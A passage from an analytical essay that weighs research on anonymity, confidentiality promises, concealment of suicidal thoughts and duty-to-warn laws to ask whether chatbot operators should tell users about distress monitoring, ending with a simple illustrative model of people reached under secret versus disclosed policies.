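Operators who defend secrecy tend to treat these effects as one. Most studies of candour also combine them, but comparing the studies helps to separate them.

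### What soldiers report when nobody can identify them

In 2008, US soldiers from an infantry brigade back from combat went through the army's routine health screening, which was not anonymous. At the same time, 1,712 of them completed an anonymous survey with similar questions. Reports of depression, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and suicidal thoughts were two to four times as common on the anonymous survey as in the routine screening. A fifth of the soldiers whose anonymous answers suggested depression or PTSD said they had been uncomfortable answering honestly in the screening.

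These soldiers had two reasons to hide their distress. The army could identify them, and it used the screening to decide whom to refer for treatment. Some may have expected a referral to harm their careers. The American comparison can't show which reason mattered more.

A British study removed the second reason. In *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?*, Fear, Seddon and colleagues (2012) gave questionnaires to 611 military personnel in Iraq in early 2009. The questionnaires alternated between anonymous ones and ones that asked for a name, service number and address. The researchers promised both groups that they wouldn't report anyone's answers to commanders or refer anyone for care.

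| | Anonymous | Identifiable |
|---|---|---|
| **Symptoms of common mental disorders** | 22.9% | 18.1% |
| **Probable PTSD** | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| **Agreed that seeking help would make them look weak** | 46.6% | 34.2% |

The gap for common mental disorders was small enough to be due to chance, which fits the idea that people mostly fear consequences. But the gap for PTSD was nearly threefold, much like the American one, even though nobody in the British study faced a referral. Only 20 people had probable PTSD, so the real effect could be anywhere from slight to very large (odds ratio 3.18, 95% confidence interval 1.13 to 8.90). Some people apparently hold back just because their name is on the form, or because they don't believe the promise that nothing will follow.

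Both studies measured the effect of losing anonymity. Neither compared secret monitoring with open monitoring, because all of these soldiers knew which form they were filling in. A chatbot notice would have a similar effect only on users who think nobody can connect their chats to them. Dana is logged in to an account with her email address, so she has less anonymity to lose, although she may not have thought about that.

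People may also be less candid when a human is listening. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* mentions a study in which nearly 60% of people who reported suicidal thoughts on an app denied them in a phone interview less than 24 hours later. Suicidal thoughts come and go, so some of those people may have been telling the truth both times. But the gap is large, and it adds to the suspicion that telling users about human reviewers would reduce candour more than telling them about software would.

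### A promise with exceptions, compared with silence

An operator that monitors for distress can't honestly promise complete confidentiality, so it can either say nothing about confidentiality or promise it with exceptions. *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (Ford and colleagues, 1997) tested both options in a randomised trial with 562 pupils at three suburban high schools in California. The pupils listened to a recording of an appointment in which the doctor promised unconditional confidentiality, promised it with conditions, or didn't mention it, depending on the group. They then answered an anonymous questionnaire about what they would tell this doctor and whether they would come back.

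Of the pupils who heard either promise, 46.5% were willing to disclose sensitive information about sexuality, drugs and mental health, compared with 39% of those who heard neither. The results for return visits separate the two promises:

| What the doctor said about confidentiality | Pupils who would return |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 93 of 175 (53%) |
| A promise with conditions | 122 of 196 (62%) |
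| An unconditional promise | 137 of 190 (72%) |

In the bottom two rows, the promise with conditions did ten percentage points worse than the unconditional one, which defenders of secrecy could cite. But a doctor can't always keep an unconditional promise, and neither can a chatbot company that passes on threats to life. The fair comparison is between the top two rows, where the promise with conditions did about nine points better. A rough calculation from the numbers of pupils gives a 95% confidence interval from −1 to 19 points, so it probably helped, but the gap could still be chance.

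The pupils were reacting to a recording and predicting what they would do, and the questions covered mental health in general, not suicide. The biggest difficulty in applying the trial to chatbots, though, is that people who are told nothing about confidentiality assume different things in different settings. In *Confidentiality in health care*, a survey of 1,295 high school students, only about a third knew that they had a right to confidentiality on specific health issues. Even a limited promise would do a lot to reassure a pupil who expects the doctor to ring her mother, but it would disappoint a chatbot user who thinks HIPAA covers her chats.

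So the trial is more encouraging about users who already suspect that someone may be reading than about those who trust the chatbot because they wrongly believe no one is. The second group might well become less candid after a notice, but keeping them misinformed to prevent that would be hard to defend.

In the same survey, a quarter of the students said they would go without health care in some situations if their parents might find out. They were asked about doctors, not software, but their answers suggest that teenagers may care as much about who receives an alert as about whether one is sent.

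### Why people hide suicidal thoughts from therapists

Fear of consequences is the best-supported explanation for why people hide distress, and much of the evidence comes from therapy. In Blanchard and Farber's *It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2020), 66 therapy clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts explained why. Seventy percent feared practical consequences outside therapy, mainly involuntary hospitalisation, which clients expected even if they admitted only mild thoughts. Shame and embarrassment were secondary reasons.

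An earlier thesis from the same research, *Concealment of Suicidal Ideation in Psychotherapy* (Blanchard, 2017), compared clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts with 612 who had been dishonest about other subjects. Given a list of possible reasons, 73% of the first group chose practical consequences, compared with 14% of the second. The two groups chose most of the other reasons about equally often. People evidently hide suicidal thoughts because the therapist may act on them, a reason that doesn't apply to most secrets.

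Blanchard also asked how a therapist could make it easier to be honest, and 64 people answered:

| What would help | People |
|---|---|
| A promise not to report their suicidal thoughts | 20 |
| An explanation, in advance, of what leads to a report | 8 |
| A say in the decision | 4 |
| Direct questions about suicide | 10 |
| Nothing the therapist could do | 13 |

Only eight clients asked for an explanation, while 20 wanted the therapist to give up the power to report. This suggests that a chatbot company's policy matters more than the wording of its notice. OpenAI's statement that it doesn't refer self-harm cases to the police is the kind of assurance many of these clients wanted. Even if Meta explained very clearly that it may call the emergency services, some users would stop writing, because the explanation would confirm what they feared.

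The sample was small, with few men or members of minorities, and Blanchard couldn't tell how many participants had been at serious risk. Participants were also explaining past decisions, and it may be easier to blame the therapist's powers than to admit shame. When participants answered in their own words, 16% mentioned embarrassment or shame, compared with 62% when they could tick it on a list.

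In larger surveys, embarrassment was the most common reason people gave for keeping things from a clinician. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* covers two online samples with about 4,500 people in total. In each, around 37% of those who had been suicidal had kept it from a clinician. More than 70% of people who had withheld something gave embarrassment as a reason, and more than half didn't want the clinician to judge or lecture them. However, the figures on reasons combine suicidal thoughts with depression, abuse and sexual assault. Blanchard's comparison suggests that people hide suicidal thoughts for different reasons, so the combined figures probably understate how often they do so because they fear the consequences.

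To the extent that people hide their distress out of shame, a notice about consequences will make little difference. Someone too embarrassed to tell her doctor about suicidal thoughts may tell a chatbot because it isn't a person. She would care mostly about whether a human reviewer might read the chat.

Other groups have similar fears. Life in Mind's *Non disclosing youth* summarises a survey of 513 Australians aged 16 to 25 who had had suicidal thoughts and had seen a mental health professional. In the survey, 39% had never told the professional about the thoughts. According to the full paper, *Non-disclosing youth*, 133 respondents worried that the professional wouldn't keep the information confidential. Only 81 said one reason for not telling was that the thoughts interfered with their lives less than other problems did.

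Most of these studies can't show whether the people who stayed silent were in danger. An exception is a set of 26 interviews with patients who had told a health provider they had no thoughts of self-harm and later attempted suicide. Psychiatric News' *Study Examines Why Patients May Not Discuss Suicidal Thoughts During Doctor Visits* (2018) reports that one reason they stayed silent was fear of what would happen if they spoke. The interviews can't show how common this is, but they show that fear of intervention can keep people who badly need help from speaking up.

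### What people do with the criteria

Patients already decide what to disclose by guessing what would get them hospitalised. In *I just held it to myself*, a study of people who had suicidal thoughts during pregnancy or after giving birth, one patient told her therapist about the thoughts but not about her level of intent or her plan, because she wanted to talk without being hospitalised. Another, who said she knew she wasn't going to kill herself, played down thoughts of harming herself because she expected providers to hospitalise her before trying therapy or medication.

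Clear criteria would have affected these two patients differently. The first had guessed correctly that a plan would worry her therapist, so an explanation would only have confirmed her reason for keeping quiet about it. The second could have learned that thoughts without a plan don't normally lead to hospital, and might have spoken more freely. Publishing criteria may therefore encourage people at lower risk to talk while doing little for those in the most danger. Counting how many people speak openly would not show this difference, because disclosing a passing thought and disclosing a plan would count the same.

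Keeping the criteria secret can also lead people to hide their distress. In *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support*, young adults described keeping suicidal thoughts to themselves because they didn't know how a professional would respond. One student had just started counselling at a university in another state and was "not sure what the reporting laws are". If the student's thoughts were mild, a two-minute explanation of those laws might have removed this reason to hide them.

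In *They'll Talk About Everything Else… But Suicidal Ideation*, clinicians who treat people connected with the military described telling clients that suicidal thoughts don't automatically mean hospital. They also promised no surprises and said they would discuss any hospital stay with the client first. The clinicians found this valuable, but they were judging their own methods, and nobody compared their clients with clients who hadn't been told these things.

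One of Blanchard's participants asked to hear the procedure in advance, "so I can decide how comfortable I am sharing". Knowing the procedure would help them decide what to withhold as well as what to disclose. Similarly, one of Trans Lifeline's interviewees wanted to know a hotline's policy in case they needed to lie. An operator that wants to respect users' choices has to accept that some will use the information to hide their distress.

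Some chatbot users already conceal information about themselves, though not always in ways that hide distress. Ten of the 21 people in Kwesi and colleagues' 2024 interviews took steps to protect themselves, mostly by leaving out or changing details that could identify them. They said this made them far more comfortable sharing their feelings. One shared most of her thoughts as long as she had removed the personal details. A classifier can look for suicidal intent without knowing a user's name, so removing such details might even improve detection if it leads people to share more. It would cause a problem only when a reviewer wanted to find the user.

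Users sometimes change their wording specifically to evade a detector. Chancellor and colleagues (2016) studied Instagram after it restricted hashtags that promoted eating disorders, and found that users had switched to altered versions of them. Users could see which hashtags no longer worked, so Instagram didn't have to publish its criteria for them to adapt. Keeping the criteria secret does little to prevent evasion when the intervention itself reveals them. A search ban reveals them immediately, while a helpline banner is less clear because users can't be sure which remark triggered it. The banner also gives them less reason to avoid that remark next time.

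The case for keeping exact thresholds and lists of phrases secret is therefore reasonable, although weaker than it looks. People at risk don't need those details to decide what to confide. The student and the second patient needed something much simpler that they didn't have, a rough idea of how serious things must be before somebody outside the room gets involved.

### Whether duty-to-warn laws led to more deaths

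Surveys and trials measure what people say they would do, but the economist Griffin Edwards used homicide rates to test the Tarasoff dissent's prediction that a duty to warn would silence patients and increase violence. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), he estimated that mandatory duty-to-warn laws raised the homicide rate by 5%, or about 0.4 deaths per 100,000 people.

States adopted these laws at different times, and some left the decision to the therapist. Edwards (2011), in *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, the dissertation that contains an earlier version of the study, used data from 1981 to 2003 and a model of this form:

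log of homicide rate = a × mandatory duty + b × optional duty + controls + state effect + year effect + error

The state effect accounts for lasting differences between, say, Louisiana and Vermont, and the year effect accounts for national trends. The number a, which was about 0.05, measures how homicide changed in states that adopted a mandatory duty, compared with states that didn't adopt one at the same time. The controls included unemployment, police spending, drug use and suicide rates. Edwards also found that the laws had no apparent effect on crimes such as car theft and larceny. An effect on those crimes would have suggested that the laws merely coincided with a general crime wave.

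These checks are sensible, but the result is hard to believe at face value. Edwards cites an estimate that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides in the United Kingdom. If the American share were similar, killings by this group would have to rise by about half to raise the total by 5%. People who avoided therapy altogether because of the law would fall outside the group, so the rise within it could be smaller. Even so, the effect is very large for a rule that many patients have probably never heard of. The crack epidemic also raised homicide much more in some states than in others during these years, and Edwards could measure the epidemic only roughly. Legal scholars also disagree about which states had a mandatory duty.

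Even if the estimate is right, the cause may be therapists refusing to treat dangerous patients because they fear a lawsuit, rather than patients staying silent. Edwards says in a footnote that the study doesn't separate the two explanations. In surveys that the dissertation cites, 25% of therapists in 1978 and 60% in 1993 thought patients had become more reluctant to talk about violent or sensitive matters. But Edwards points out that therapists had a motive to exaggerate, since the laws increased their liability.

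In a companion study, *Tarasoff, duty to warn laws, and suicide*, Edwards (2013) found about 9% more teenage suicides in states with these laws and no effect among adults. Edwards took the teenage figure as a sign that the laws change what happens between therapist and patient. This is possible, but the laws concern threats to other people, and it isn't obvious why they would make so many teenagers lose trust in therapy without affecting adults.

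The more basic problem with applying these studies to distress monitoring is that the laws changed what therapists had to do, not just what they told patients. The studies compare states with and without a duty to warn, so they can't separate the effect of the duty from the effect of patients knowing about it. If the results hold up, they are a reason to limit third-party alerts, but they are little help in deciding whether a company that sends alerts should hide this from users.

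### How many people each policy would reach

The studies above don't show how many chatbot users would hide their distress after seeing a notice, because none of them randomly assigned people in real conversations to see one. A simple model with invented numbers can at least show which unknowns matter.

Suppose that 1,000 users are at risk. If the monitoring is secret and nobody finds out, 60% of them write openly about how they feel, and the system detects 80% of those:

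people reached = 1,000 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 480

If the operator's notice frightens people, so that only 50% write openly, the system reaches 400 people. If the notice reassures them and 65% write openly, the system reaches 520. The evidence from therapy suggests that the outcome depends largely on what the operator can truthfully promise in the notice. There is no reason to expect people to respond the same way to "We may contact the police" as to "We'll show you a helpline, and we won't contact anyone without telling you first."

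Secrets also get out. Suppose that a share r of the 1,000 discover the secret monitoring, from a news story or another user, and that only 30% of them write openly afterwards because they feel deceived. The system then reaches:

1,000 × 0.80 × [0.60 × (1 − r) + 0.30 × r] = 480 − 240r

| Policy | People who write openly | People reached |
|---|---|---|
| Secret, and nobody finds out | 600 | 480 |
| Secret, and 10% find out | 570 | 456 |
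| Secret, and a third find out | 500 | 400 |
| Secret, and half find out | 450 | 360 |
| Notice that frightens people | 500 | 400 |
| Notice that reassures people | 650 | 520 |

If more than a third of people at risk know about the monitoring, not announcing it reaches fewer of them than even the frightening notice does. It reaches fewer than the reassuring notice does even if none of them know.

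The one-third figure depends on the assumption that finding out is much worse than being told. In general, secrecy loses its advantage when

r > (openness under secrecy − openness after notice) ÷ (openness under secrecy − openness after finding out)

With the numbers above, secrecy loses its advantage once (60 − 50) ÷ (60 − 30), or one third, of people have found out. If people who found out were less upset and 45% of them still wrote openly, secrecy would keep its advantage until two thirds had found out. If they reacted exactly as they would to a notice, secrecy would never do worse than the notice. If the notice cut openness only to 55%, with the other numbers unchanged, secrecy would lose its advantage once one person in six had found out.

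None of the studies measures how people react when they discover that a system has secretly monitored them for distress. The uproar over ChatGPT's safety router suggests that they can get very angry, but angry customers don't necessarily stop confiding in the product, and most of them weren't in crisis. The 30% is therefore the least certain number in the model, and an operator that kept its monitoring secret would be relying on it.

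Secret monitoring also depends on few people finding out, which is unlikely if it leads to visible interventions. In the secret version, the system reaches 480 of the 1,000 people. If the intervention is a phone call to a relative or a visit from the police, those 480 will know about the monitoring the next time they feel suicidal, even without press coverage. With r at 0.48, the formula gives about 365 people reached, and the real number would probably be lower because everyone the system flagged had been writing openly. A notice wouldn't prevent all of this loss, since some people would stop writing openly after a police visit even if they had known it could happen, but they would have less reason to feel tricked.

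Publishing the criteria would also change the detection rate. Suppose that knowing them helps some people avoid detection, so that the system detects 70% of those who write openly instead of 80%. The share of people who write openly would then have to rise from 60% to almost 69% for the system to detect the same 480 people. A more detailed notice seems unlikely to produce that large an increase, which is another reason to explain the consequences fully and the criteria only in outline.

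The model treats people as either open or silent, although the patient who mentioned her thoughts but not her plan was in between. It also leaves out people who move to another chatbot, where the monitoring may be better or worse, and people who aren't at risk, although a notice could help them to avoid, or at least understand, a mistaken flag.

The model also leaves out the value of open talk itself. Purohit and Heuer's participants used chatbots to calm down, sort out their thoughts and feel less alone, and someone who stops writing loses that whether or not a classifier would have flagged her. Counting this benefit wouldn't move the one-third threshold, because in the model 80% of the people who write openly are always reached, so a policy that leads more people to write openly also reaches more people. The benefit would matter more if interventions sometimes do harm. The model counts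 a person as "reached" whether she gets a helpline number she can use or a police visit she didn't want, and someone who got the police visit might have been better off talking to a chatbot that never flagged her.
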